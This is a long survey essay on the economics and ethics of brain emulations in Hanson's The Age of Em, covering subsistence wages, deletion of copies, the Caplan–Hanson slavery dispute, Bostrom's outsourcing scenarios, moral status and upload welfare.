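Suppose a standard upload checks ten contracts an hour at $1 each and costs $10 an hour to run. An equally careful upload that averages nine and a half contracts earns $9.50 and loses 50 cents an hour. Offering to work for less would increase the loss, and a loan would only delay the problem. A human who was 5 percent slower than her colleagues in a trade paying $40 an hour would earn $38 and could still pay her rent.

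A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, described competition among uploads as an auction for computing time. In the reader's account, uploads that even barely preferred life to death would bid everything they earned to keep running. Only the most productive could win, and the rest would die.

How harsh the auction would be depends on how close wages come to the cost of running an upload. In a review on his blog, Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey asks whether Hanson means wages 50 percent or 1 percent above subsistence, and thinks he hints at 50 percent. If hardware cost $10, an upload could survive on a standard wage of $15 while producing a third less than its rivals. At a standard wage of $10.10, producing just over 1 percent less would be fatal. McCluskey says the book gives uploads some ability to restrain wage competition, though less than they would like. Modest restraint would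 be enough to give a slow worker a reasonable margin.

An upload could also fall behind without getting worse, because someone might train a better version of a rival. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects emulated brains to become less flexible as they accumulate experience, until they can no longer learn new skills that pay. An upload that reached this point and could not earn its subsistence would face erasure, "either by choice or otherwise".

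### From a 1994 essay to a book

Hanson first published the argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an article in the futurist magazine *Extropy*. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care either way about having a double, so she agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. The copy might even start out owing money for its own hardware, as long as its wages would cover the repayments and some minimum standard of living.

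Most lawyers might refuse such an offer. But if even a few accept, and nobody stops them, they will keep copying themselves until wages across the profession approach the lowest that any capable upload lawyer will accept. Many of the lawyers will then be copies of the one who accepts that wage.

In this version of the argument, wages might at first stop falling well above subsistence because, as Hanson acknowledged, few people who would make productive uploads today would work for so little. He expected wages to fall further because uploads willing to accept less would be copied more, and because investors would seek out people like them. He didn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because they would keep leisure that made them more productive in the long run, though not "frills." A copy that ran out of money would, he wrote, be "evicted" from its brain and body.

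The bioethicist James Hughes attacked the essay in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* as a "dismal, elitist utopia". He and Hanson debated it by email in 2006, and a journal Hughes edited published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hughes thought Hanson had presented a political choice as inevitable. He wanted governments to redistribute wealth from rich to poor, limit working hours and, if necessary, control how fast uploads reproduced.

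Hanson replied that economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is simplest, and that he was not recommending it. He also argued that the only way to keep uploads' wages far above their running costs would be to prevent most of them from existing. In the example of the $40 million wage bill, if hardware costs $10, a minimum wage of $20 would leave 2 million uploads in work instead of 4 million. Hughes accepted this. He compared it to compulsory schooling, which reduces parents' financial incentive to have children, and said that people who might exist in future have no rights.

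They also disagreed about enforcement. Hanson imagined a world where the hardware to run an upload costs $1 a year and the law sets an upload's wage at $100 a year. An upload who wants to start a business with 10,000 employees would legally have to pay them $1 million a year, but he could run 10,000 hidden copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding them. The copies would be unlikely to report him. To catch him, inspectors might have to check every computer capable of running an upload, and every country would have to cooperate. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance, but thought technology would make surveillance cheaper.

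Hanson guessed that regulation could raise uploads' wages at most tenfold, perhaps from $1 a year to $10, and concluded that wages would stay very low by today's standards. But if an upload's hardware costs $1 a year, $10 is ten times what it needs to survive, and a human who earned ten times what they needed to survive would be comfortable. So by Hanson's own estimate, regulation could lift uploads well out of poverty, although it would greatly reduce their number.

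### Copies that end on schedule

Hanson (2016) expanded the essay into a detailed picture of an upload society in *The Age of Em*. He predicts that most uploads will be spurs, temporary copies that end after a short task. If so, most deletions would not be caused by failure at work.

Spurs, which are copies that last only for a short task, would be cheaper to employ than long-lived uploads, largely because they wouldn't need hardware while resting. If hardware costs $10 an hour, an upload that works for eight hours a day and rests for sixteen costs $240 a day, or $30 per hour of work. A spur could do the same eight hours of work for $80, or $10 per hour. Hanson told io9 that the saving is so large that most working uploads would be short-lived.

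He pointed out that owners could retire a copy by running it slowly instead of deleting it. Hardware costs fall roughly in proportion to speed, so an upload that costs $10 an hour at its working speed would cost about a cent an hour at a thousandth of that speed, or $88 a year. A worker on a subsistence wage would have nothing to spare for this, and an employer who paid for it would have higher costs than one who deleted its spurs. Deletion would therefore be common if enough uploads were willing to make copies without a promise of retirement.

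### The dispute over slavery

In 2011, Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson almost completely agreed that intelligent machines would greatly outnumber humans and earn only subsistence wages. But when Hanson's book came out in 2016, Caplan was much more pessimistic than Hanson about how people would treat uploads, and predicted that most would effectively be slaves.

Writing on Econlib in 2016, Caplan expected people to have little sympathy for uploads and to treat them worse than they treat other mammals, more like characters in a video game. He therefore expected that the law would not protect them. The humans who made the first uploads would also choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, so they could enslave the copies if that were profitable.

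Caplan thinks threats would be profitable because owners could use copies to learn exactly what a worker could do. They could run a few dozen copies with "life-or-death incentives", see what they achieved, and threaten all later copies with pain if they did worse. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, on the blog Bet On It, he explains that slave owners often offered rewards as well because they did not know how much each slave could produce, so a high quota led to many useless punishments. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine slaves in ten. An owner of copies could set a quota that every copy could meet. Caplan also expects makers to choose docile, robot-like minds, which would need fewer threats.

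Hanson first replies, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the makers would need volunteers who expected decent treatment, or would have to kill people. Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* adds that the volunteers would be successful people at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. This is a good reason to expect the first uploads to begin life with legal protection, but they would have no control over what happens to their copies centuries of subjective time later. Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal, one productive slave could supply enough copies to fill every slave job. His 1994 essay also suggested that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, who had themselves frozen at death in the hope of revival. These patients would have volunteered long before they could inspect the terms.

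His second reply is that terrified people do complex jobs badly. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, he says research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine physical labour. He says uploads would be more like the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not motivated by fear of pain. Caplan answers that the research was done on workers who are free to quit. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of death and produced a bomb quickly.

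The Soviet case shows that frightened people can do difficult science, but not that fear improved their work. American scientists who were free to resign had built a bomb four years earlier, and the Soviet team had stolen American designs to work from. One of Caplan's readers argued that a slave owner can offer every reward an ordinary employer can and add threats, so slaves should produce at least as much as free workers. That assumes a slave will trust a reward that the owner could take back. Another reader, John Hare, had employed a prisoner on work release who could not risk disagreeing with him, because even a baseless complaint would have sent the man back to prison. Hare found that the man was more productive later, once he was free. This is only one worker, but his case suggests that fear could hurt complex work by keeping employees from telling the boss that a plan is bad.

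### Whether slavery would pay

Hanson gave io9 another reason to doubt that owners would bother with slavery, saying it "offers little profit when wages are near subsistence". An owner's profit is the difference between what a slave produces and what it costs to keep the slave alive. If the wage for the work is $40 an hour and the slave costs $10 an hour to run, the owner keeps $30, but if the wage falls to $10, the owner keeps nothing. A reader of Overcoming Bias added that if uploads earned only 0.1 percent more than subsistence, spending even that much on monitoring them would use up the whole surplus.

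The argument works if slaves and free workers are equally productive, a point Caplan and Hanson dispute. Suppose fear makes an enslaved upload 10 percent more productive, and it does $11 worth of work an hour on hardware that costs $10 an hour. Owners will copy it until the price of the work falls enough to eliminate the extra dollar. A free upload in the same trade will then earn about $9.10 an hour, too little to pay for its hardware. If fear makes the slave 10 percent less productive, the slave owners will go out of business instead. Competition near subsistence would magnify a small difference in either direction, so slavery might be almost universal in one trade and absent from another.

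In his review of the economics of slavery, Hanson describes slavery as a bundle of rights over a person's pain, actions and income, which an owner can combine in several ways. Under "full control", the owner dictates the slave's actions and enforces them with pain, as on a galley or a cotton plantation. Under "mixed control", slaves decide many details of their work and keep some of what they earn. Under debt, people choose their own jobs and homes but must repay a loan. In a "ransom", the owner sells the rights back to the slave or the slave's associates. Hanson thinks full control might be most efficient for a few jobs in an upload economy, but that most jobs would be too complex for it and debt would work well enough.

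But debt brings back much of the threat that Hanson considers counterproductive. A free upload that owes money for its hardware will stop running if it misses enough payments, so it has to work to avoid being shut off, even if nobody threatens it with pain. Much of Hanson's case against Caplan depends on fear harming complex work. If it does, lenders would have a reason to give skilled uploads some security, such as savings or a guaranteed period of running time. That would keep wages for skilled work somewhat above bare subsistence.

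### What the history supports

Hanson also argues that slavery was rare in history, and that even where it was common, slaves were usually a minority. He puts their share at about 10 percent in both the Roman Empire and the US South. The economist Bradley Hansen corrected several of these claims in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016). Slaves made up at least 25 percent of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57 percent in South Carolina. These figures don't settle whether most societies had few slaves, but they show that slavery could become the normal condition of workers where it was legal and suited to a profitable crop.

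Hanson suggests that Southern owners may have kept slaves, rather than letting them buy their freedom with loans, because credit markets were poor, though he thinks a likelier reason is that full control made plantations more productive. He also lists better credit markets among the trends that discourage slavery today. Bradley Hansen replies that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves. Good credit markets in an upload economy might therefore help buyers acquire enslaved uploads as readily as they help uploads buy their freedom. Hanson also describes indentured servitude, in which people sold their labour for a fixed period, as selling oneself into slavery for a limited time, which makes slavery look milder than it was. Bradley Hansen objects that historians do not regard the two as equivalent.

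The last correction concerns owners' sexual abuse of enslaved people. Hanson wrote that white men fathered only 1 or 2 percent of slave babies. Bradley Hansen reports that as many as 10 percent of former slaves interviewed by African Americans said their father was white. He adds that even 1 or 2 percent could involve a large share of owners, because most enslaved people lived on plantations with at least 15 people. An argument about output doesn't account for this abuse, because owners did not commit it to increase production.

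Hanson once thought the harm of slavery in the South came mainly from threats of pain used to get more simple work done. A collection of slave owners' advice on management changed his mind, according to Overcoming Bias' *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*. A reader of Overcoming Bias quoted his remark that dominant groups justify their rules as help when they are "actually more trying to display their dominance". If that is true of people who own uploads, some would mistreat them even where kindness was more profitable. Such owners would lose out to competitors only if the cruelty reduced output enough to matter.

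### Supervising faster minds

McCluskey raised a practical difficulty in the comments on Caplan's post. If a human owner checked on workers once a day, fast uploads would go years of their own time between inspections. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. Senior managers might run even faster and do millennia of work between inspections. A company that waited for its human owner's decisions would lose to one that let its managers decide.

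McCluskey also doubts that owners would know what uploads could do, because tests can measure this only for work that stays the same over long periods of subjective time. Testing a few dozen copies might show how fast a mind can check contracts, but not what it should achieve in ten years of running a legal department.

Owners could use uploads to supervise other uploads. McCluskey expects upload managers to sympathise with their staff, as human managers do, but Caplan notes that plantation owners chose overseers for their lack of sympathy. An owner who found one unsympathetic upload could copy it. The Overcoming Bias reader who worried about monitoring costs also suggested that an owner could avoid them by raising one upload under extreme punishment and then copying it. Every copy would remember the punishment and might expect more, even if nobody was watching. The cost of punishing one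 upload would be spread over a million workers. The speed of uploads would therefore make it hard for humans to manage them directly, but would not by itself free them.

### Where the argument could fail

Hanson's result depends on free copying, which includes having enough uploads that are willing to copy themselves and have not organised to keep wages up. He suggested in 1994 that some families of copies might decide centrally how many of themselves to make, to control prices. In the example, a family that supplied the whole trade could stop at 2 million members and earn $20 an hour each, but one rival family with the same skills would bring the wage back down. Governments could also limit copying by law, though John Smith's hidden staff shows how tempting cheating would be.

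The result also covers only wages, so an upload that owned shares or received public money could live well on a subsistence wage. But if copying is free, it would erode a cash grant to every upload just as it erodes high wages. If hardware costs $10 an hour and the government pays each upload $5, a copy can survive on a wage of $5, so people will keep making copies until there are 8 million uploads, each still with only $10 an hour in total. A grant to each family of copies would avoid this, since making another copy would bring in no more money. But governments would then have to decide who is poor. As Hanson pointed out to Hughes, a family with a million poor members might be rich as a whole. Hughes found this troubling too, and wondered whether a legislature might need one chamber for personalities and another for bodies.

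Hanson's scenario also assumes secure property. He warned that if thieves stole a single copy of an upload, they might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. Those copies would also compete with free uploads for work. Uploads might also seize human property. Caplan calculated that if each generation of uploads had a 0.5 percent chance of taking everything from humans, the chance would be about 40 percent in a single human year, because uploads would live through so many generations. Hanson thinks close legal and social ties between humans and uploads would make this less likely, but offers no guarantee. Even after a revolt, wages could stay under pressure because the new owners of the hardware could still fill it with copies.

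The most doubtful assumption is that uploads would be worth employing. Hanson's 1994 essay assumed that people would learn to copy brains before they could design equally capable AI, and said that competitive human-level AI would end the upload era. Before his book came out, he told io9 that at the rate of progress AI researchers had described to him, machines would take two to four centuries to match humans in most areas. By 2026 that estimate looked much too slow. Companies were selling AI systems that could write software and draft contracts, while nobody had emulated even a fly's brain. A reader of Econlib had objected in 2016 that nobody would emulate the world's best taxi driver to run a driverless car, because there would be cheaper ways to do the job. Uploads might still find work that AI did badly or that customers wanted a person to do. In other jobs, cheaper AI would push their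 wages below subsistence. If an AI could check ten contracts for $2, an upload that needed $10 of hardware to do the same work could still charge no more than $2, and would need savings or a benefactor to keep running.

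## Could competition breed minds that no longer have moral status?

An upload that costs more to run than its rivals could try to change itself to compete. It might use software to do its arithmetic, or pay someone to edit out its boredom. Enough changes of this kind could remove whatever gives it moral status, though being poor would not itself affect that status.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) disputes the belief that evolution reliably makes things better. He argues that past progress may have been luck and that the traits people value may not always aid survival. He describes two futures in which technology keeps improving but life goes badly wrong.

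In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. People enjoy jokes, music and love partly because such tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. If the most competitive uploads are those that work without pause, perhaps on improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure", these pleasures will last only where they help uploads compete.

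In "The Mindless Outsourcers", consciousness may disappear. Scientists learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded brain that do particular jobs and connect them to parts of other brains. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which leads makers to adopt standard designs. An upload first buys time on an arithmetic module to do its accounts. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to manage its affairs. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves, which Bostrom compares to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, are less efficient and lose out over time.

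Bostrom thinks the most efficient arrangement might be roughly the size and shape of a human mind, but he sees no strong reason to expect this. It could be a single module or a vast colony of them, and either might lack moral status. Most people assume that a surgeon who removes a diseased piece of brain does not harm the piece, and that a corporation has no feelings beyond those of its staff. A world run by such modules or colonies could be rich and technologically advanced, yet be "an uninhabited society". Bostrom does not object to machines replacing humans merely because they are machines, since he thinks conscious machines would matter too.

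Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips doesn't cover outsourcing, because his chips do exactly what the neurons did, while a company would buy a module because it worked differently and more cheaply. A functionalist can therefore believe both that faithful uploads are conscious and that outsourcing would eventually end their consciousness. Outsourcing one skill would probably have little effect, since people who use calculators still have feelings. But nobody knows which functions consciousness depends on. The loss could also be hard to detect, since an outsourced language module might go on making cheerful remarks about the work because customers liked them.

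Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which covers artificial minds in general as well as brain emulations. According to *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's summary, he suggests that such minds may eventually lack consciousness if being conscious is not the most effective way to earn wages. He also expects outsourcing to make them less distinct as individuals. If a thousand uploads shared one executive module, it would be hard to say how many beings had interests, even if something in the system could still feel.

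### Why reluctance might not prevent it

Bostrom argues that a few people willing to give up their leisure or personality could copy themselves until they dominated the population, even though most people would presumably refuse. The number of copies could double in days. Uploads could check each copy for errors, but this would not prevent changes from learning, enhancement or new combinations of modules.

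Some things people value might survive as signals, as a peacock's tail advertises the bird's health. Bostrom doubts this too. Many natural displays exist to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates to reproduce. An auditing firm could also inspect a mind and certify its abilities with fewer resources than the mind would need to prove them by writing poetry. Any displays that did survive might not be worth having. Chiefs among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying great amounts of wealth.

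Uploads that still enjoyed life might keep their numbers but own a shrinking share of the world's resources. Bostrom would still call this a disaster because other minds would be using resources that could have supported better lives. Competition would reduce these uploads' share of the population but would not change their moral status.

He presents all this as a possibility, and says there is no strong reason to believe either that competition favours such minds or that it doesn't.

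### Workers with nothing but work in their heads

Editing could change uploads faster than outsourcing could. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, finds the future in *The Age of Em* much more disturbing than Hanson does. Hanson expects that many productive uploads might accept "tweaks" to suppress sexual desire. Alexander replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this.

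Alexander worries more about stimulants. Drugs such as Adderall focus attention, but they can be addictive and harm the body. An upload has no body, and its operator could restore it from a backup if something went wrong. Employers could therefore apply the drug's effect permanently, and only to the brain regions where it helped. An upload drafting contracts would be unable to let its mind wander. He also imagines bosses controlling their workers' reward centres, which he considers more abject than slavery.

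Alexander places these workers on a path towards the "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from his reading of the writer Nick Land. In his example, a car battery company replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm and its chief executive with software. Eventually it sells batteries only for trucks that supply other automated companies, and nobody wants the final product. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between this and a world of heavily edited uploads. He is also unsure what it would mean for those uploads to be conscious, since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness.

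But a mind can be conscious without doing anything interesting with its consciousness. A worker who can think only about contracts may still feel strain or satisfaction. If uploads can feel at all, an employer who controlled their reward centres would have terrible power over beings whose interests count. On a sentience-based view, the edits Alexander describes would remove moral status only if they also removed feeling.

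### Hanson's defence of the ordinary mind

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that human traits are harder to discard than Alexander thinks. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this does not seem to be mainly because they are better motivated. Letting their minds wander helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex can help build them. Because these traits helped our ancestors compete, Hanson expects employers to adapt them rather than strip them out. He cites Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding full-time job. Hanson doubts that drugs to suppress Alexander's other interests would make him much more productive.

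One of Hanson's readers answered that a small edit would be enough. In the reader's example, researchers modify an upload so that it does the same work with 10 percent less processing power, and the upload pays them 5 percent of its wages. If an ordinary upload costs $10 an hour to run, the modified one costs $9, plus about 50 cents for the researchers. Once copying had pushed the wage down to about $9.50, every unmodified upload would lose about 50 cents an hour. Researchers would therefore have a strong incentive to keep finding such edits, and buyers would reject only those that damaged the work.

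Tom West, one of Caplan's readers, thought researchers might also edit out self-awareness. He agreed with Hanson that nobody yet knows how to do this, but he could not imagine scientists emulating a whole brain without first learning far more about how every component works, especially since they would have unlimited copies to experiment on.

Hanson limits his claim to the early upload era. His defence is convincing for that period, when crude edits would probably do more harm than good. It is weaker against Bostrom, who thinks a human type of mind may be best only within the limits of biological brains. The early era might also be short by human standards. According to Alexander, Hanson expects the whole upload era to last only a year or two of clock time, though the uploads would experience it as millennia.

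### Would employers copy the docile?

An employer who could not edit minds could still choose which ones to copy. Caplan (2016) asks why uploads would not mostly come from "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", who would need few threats. Caplan adds that slave owners sent rebellious people to "breakers", whose job was to make them docile.

Hanson found no data on docility among slaves, so he turned to personality research. According to Overcoming Bias, psychologists treat docility as part of passivity, which is associated most strongly with neuroticism, but also with agreeableness and low openness to new experience. Agreeable people tend to be more productive in most jobs, but neurotic people are less productive, and the effect of openness depends on the job. This makes docility a poor guide to productivity. Hanson's figures on slave prices slightly support Caplan, however, because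 buyers in the American South valued a guarantee that a slave would not run away.

Hanson also repeats his point that the first uploads would have to be volunteers. In *Imagine A Mars Boom*, he imagines companies competing to send a thousand excellent workers on a one-way trip to Mars, where an extremely valuable material has been found. Many people on Earth regard Martians as aliens and would not mind enslaving them, but the best workers would not sign up for slavery. One reader objected that docile people accept lower pay for the same work, so the highest earners are a biased sample of the most productive people. Another replied that the bias would be small, because rival employers would make better offers to anyone badly underpaid.

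Hanson and Caplan tried to measure their disagreement. In an answer that Hanson added to *My Questions For Bryan*, Caplan estimated that at least 90 percent of the book's details were wrong if uploads were robot-like slaves. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan drew them from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, and published his verdicts on Econlib. For example, Hanson had written that uploads, who never get physically sick, might plead mental illness to escape social obligations. Caplan answered that robot-like uploads would not want to make excuses. He concluded that the book was "only 80% wrong".

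In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson scored the same exercise differently. He counted 23 quotations and set aside four, because Caplan had misread two, could not judge one and disputed only a word in the fourth. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19, or 63 percent. Six of those disagreements came from the assumption that uploads would be robot-like, and Hanson put the figure at 31 percent without them.

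These percentages measure how often Caplan agrees with Hanson, which is weak evidence about how uploads would behave. They do show how much depends on one assumption. Hanson complained that Caplan cited no research for it and asked him to name any highly productive workers who fit the description. Caplan holds that standard academic theory does not predict which people would be copied.

Even if Caplan is right, selecting docile people would not lower anyone's moral status. Humble workaholics already exist, and they have the same status as their more assertive colleagues. Caplan gives uploads no moral weight because he thinks they would not be conscious, which has nothing to do with their docility.

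### Four kinds of worker

Suppose competition produces four workers from the scan of Ana, the accountant. The keen worker has an ordinary human mind and likes doing accounts. The blunted worker can reason and plan, but feels pain, grief and joy only faintly. The planless worker feels as strongly as Ana does but lives from one task to the next, with no wishes about its future. The unfeeling worker does accounts perfectly and feels nothing. The main theories of moral status would treat them differently.

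| What status rests on | Keen | Blunted | Planless | Unfeeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to feel | Same as Ana | Has status, with less suffering to weigh | Has status, and its pain counts as much as Ana's | None |
| Ability to reason and plan a life | Full | Full | Less than full | Full, unless real reasoning requires consciousness |
| Having goals and acting on them | Same as Ana | Same as Ana | Some, tied to the current task | Some, if the goals are its own |
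| Relationships, or what the being could have been | Already has full status | Already has full status | Perhaps higher than its abilities suggest | Doubtful |

The keen worker clearly keeps its moral status, just as a woman who loves accountancy is no less of a person for it. Whether its life is happy is a separate question. The blunted worker also seems to keep its status, as does a patient whose medicine dulls her feelings. A utilitarian would give a faint pain less weight than a severe one, but would do the same if Ana felt both.

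Theories disagree most about the worker without plans. Employers might well want one, since a spur that will run for an hour doesn't need plans for next year. If full status requires the ability to plan a life, it might be permissible to sacrifice this worker to save several humans. Newborns have no plans either, and people who give them full status often point to what they will become. That argument doesn't extend to a worker that someone resets every morning, because it will never become anything else. Kagan's view might still protect this worker, because it could easily have had plans. For example, if Ana's original scan is still on file, the worker's owner could have run that instead.

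The unfeeling worker has no moral status if status requires sentience. If status depends on having goals, it matters whether the goals are the worker's own. When a hired executive module pursues whatever its latest client asks for, those goals may belong to nobody. Bostrom's mindless outsourcers could therefore lack moral status even on theories that do not require feeling. Theories based on species membership would exclude all four workers.

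### How removing a capacity can wrong someone

If a company runs Ana's upload and removes its capacity to feel without its consent, it wrongs the upload that existed before the edit. This holds even if nothing the company later does to the unfeeling worker can wrong that worker. Murder likewise wrongs the person who was alive, although the corpse has no interests. The same applies to a smaller loss. A surgeon who lobotomises an unwilling patient wrongs her even if she no longer minds afterwards.

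Bostrom suggests a safeguard he calls a "safety pact". Before changing itself, an upload would give trusted agents, perhaps including a copy of itself, the power to reverse any change it would not have approved beforehand. He proposes this to stop basic preferences from drifting by accident, but prior approval is also a reasonable test of whether a deliberate edit wrongs someone. The test works badly if the upload is desperate. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* expects that some people facing starvation would agree to extensive changes to their minds for little more than a promise not to leave them in abject pain.

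The harder case is a company that edits a stored file before running it. Ana's first upload keeps all its abilities, and the new worker never had any others. If the company had run the copy for an hour before editing it, there would have been someone to wrong, and an hour seems a small difference to matter so much morally. One response is that Ana and her first upload have a say over what others make from her mind. Another is that it can be wrong to create a being with such a limited life, but this applies only if that life can go well or badly, so an unfeeling worker made from an edited file might have no complaint. A competitive company would probably prefer this method because it could edit the file once and start every copy from the result.

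## Would a life of competitive work be good or bad for an upload?

An upload with full moral status could have a miserable life or a very good one. The keen worker from Ana's scan, for example, has an ordinary human mind and spends most of its waking hours doing accounts in a pleasant virtual office. It wants to go on living, and it knows that its employer will delete it if its output falls too low. Whether this life is good for it depends on what makes any life good, and on how the work and the threat of deletion would feel.

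### Three accounts of welfare

Philosophers have three main accounts of welfare, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, so the keen worker's welfare would depend on how it feels from hour to hour. Suppose it works for twelve hours of each subjective day, relaxes for four and sleeps for the rest. If an hour of work is worth 1 point of pleasure and an hour of leisure is worth 3, the day adds up to 24. A faint worry about deletion that took half a point off every waking hour, leisure included, would reduce the total to 16. A worry that took off two points an hour would reduce it to −8, and a hedonist would judge the life bad.

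Desire theories measure welfare by how far people get what they want. The keen worker wants to stay alive and do its job well, and it gets both as long as it keeps up. It may also have wants left over from Ana's life that it can't satisfy, such as holding her daughter. If it stopped missing the girl, it would have one fewer frustrated desire, but it is hard to believe its life would have improved. The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar worry about very poor people, who may learn to want only what they can get. Some desire theorists therefore count only the wants a person would have if she were well informed and under no pressure.

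Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. These commonly include friendship, knowledge, achievement and control over one's own life. The keen worker would have real achievements, since somebody uses the accounts. It might also have closer colleagues than Ana ever did, since whole teams of uploads would often start life together and almost never break up, according to the website for Hanson's book. But it would have little control over its days, and children would be rare. It also might not always know whether it was in a simulation, because Hanson expects uploads to agree to spend some time in simulations they cannot tell from reality. Uploads who suspect they are in one have a reason to behave loyally.

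### Hanson's case for the life

In a passage Caplan quotes from the book, Hanson argues that poor uploads would escape most of what makes poverty terrible. They need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or grime. Because of automation, their work would be at least modestly challenging. Being poor would carry less shame than it does in a rich country, because nearly everyone they knew would be poor too. They could have excellent entertainment in their free time and a comfortable retirement once they could no longer compete. This assumes that employers would not reintroduce pain as a threat, as Caplan expects slave owners to do.

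The work would also go to people who are good at it and inclined to do a lot of it. Hanson told Alexander that the people we most admire today tend to be workaholics, and that he could not see why the lives of similarly devoted uploads would lack value. He expects them to work perhaps twelve hours per subjective day, or 72 hours in a six-day week. On Overcoming Bias, he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Humans can therefore work such hours, though few people today would choose to.

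Hanson adds that wages near subsistence are normal. Almost all humans lived on them until a few hundred years ago, and a billion people still did when he wrote the book. Caplan replied that no middle-class American parents would feel better about their child's future poverty if they learned that most people in history had been poor. Hanson answered that he had meant to supply a relevant fact, not to reassure anyone.

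Critics who think no life at subsistence could be worth living have to say the same about most human lives so far, because most people have lived at subsistence. If those lives were worth living despite toothache and famine, an upload's life without either might be better. But this comparison leaves out hardships that only uploads might face, such as being deleted for falling 5 percent behind their competitors.

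Comfort may also matter less than Hanson suggests. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, he wrote that poor uploads would live in surroundings we would consider very luxurious. A reader replied that freedom from pain and cold brings a fixed benefit, and that luxury can give only so much pleasure. Another reader thought that people need something to be enthusiastic about more than they need comfort. The keen worker would have that if it loved accountancy, and luxurious surroundings wouldn't replace it.

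### Armstrong's reply

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenged Hanson's optimism in an online debate. He argued that selection would fill the upload world with minds that cling to life, whether or not they are happy.

Hanson's own account of copying suggests how competition could select for uploads that want to live, even if they don't enjoy life. In 1994, he wrote that falling wages would favour capable people "who value life even when life is hard". Suppose two uploads are equally good at accounts. One finds life on a subsistence wage bleak but is terrified of dying, so it accepts every offer to pay for another copy, and its copies do the same. The other is cheerful but thinks a life without free afternoons isn't worth starting, so it refuses. After ten rounds of doubling, there is still only one cheerful accountant, but there are 1,024 who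 find life bleak and would all say they want to live.

Hanson said Armstrong seemed to regard the typical human life in history as not worth living, which would make people like Armstrong a rare exception. Armstrong replied that he would have preferred those lives to be better rather than more numerous. He said he would accept a future without mathematicians, academics or any copy of himself if that avoided a world full of death and with little individual choice. When someone pressed Hanson to compare his scenario with life now, he said it would add trillions of uploads "with lives worth living" to the billions of humans, and that this sounded good to him.

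Armstrong's point about selection matters even if a large number of lives can make up for their lower quality, because Hanson's total is good only if the trillions of lives are worth living. If uploads were copied because they were willing to live such lives, their willingness is poor evidence that the lives are worth living.

Hanson also denies that uploads would live in terror in a world with many deletions. He thinks how often they felt afraid would depend on their psychology and how they thought about ending. He expects most uploads to see the end of a spur as much like forgetting an afternoon. This is plausible for a spur that agreed to the arrangement beforehand. The comparison is less reassuring for the keen worker, which wants to go on living and whose recent years no other copy remembers.

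Armstrong's argument also doesn't show that uploads would be unhappy. Employers want output, and someone paralysed by fear of death would probably make mistakes. If the cheerful accountant would do better work, an investor might offer it the free afternoons to get copies of it. Hanson expects successful uploads to be less neurotic than most people. Competition could therefore select for both a will to live and a stable temperament.

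### Wanting and liking

Research on animals suggests one way someone could want more of a life they do not enjoy. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting, the drive to get something, from liking, the pleasure of having it.

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, measures liking in rats by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. When Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the animals stopped seeking food and would have starved beside it, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. In another experiment, his team stimulated part of the brain whenever a rat touched a rod that shocked it, and some rats kept returning to the rod. People with addictions often describe craving a drug they no longer enjoy.

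A faithful emulation would reproduce both systems. The keen worker might want another day as a heavy smoker wants a cigarette, and get little pleasure from it. People also want to go on living for reasons other than pleasure, such as fear of dying or a promise to someone they love. A translator who read the exchange between Hanson and Armstrong wrote that she had a good husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and did not want to die. Yet if someone proposed to create another person to live the same 56 years, she would ask why on earth they wanted to. She seems to have thought her life worth continuing but not worth starting, and a decision to make a copy is about whether to start a life.

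A reader of Overcoming Bias took the objection to an extreme, arguing that if everyone believed suicide led to eternal torture, nobody would want to kill themselves, and every life would count as worth living no matter how badly others abused the person. Hanson expects uploads to have a right to suicide in most places, which answers the objection about legal barriers to suicide but not the one about fear.

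If copying favours uploads that want to live, an upload's wish to live becomes weaker evidence that it is happy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all people and half of all uploads are happy and the rest are miserable. If 95 percent of happy people and 60 percent of miserable people want to live on, learning that someone wants to live raises the chance that she is happy from 50 to about 61 percent. If selection has raised those shares to 99.9 and 99 percent among uploads, learning that an upload wants to live raises the chance that it is happy to only 50.2 percent.

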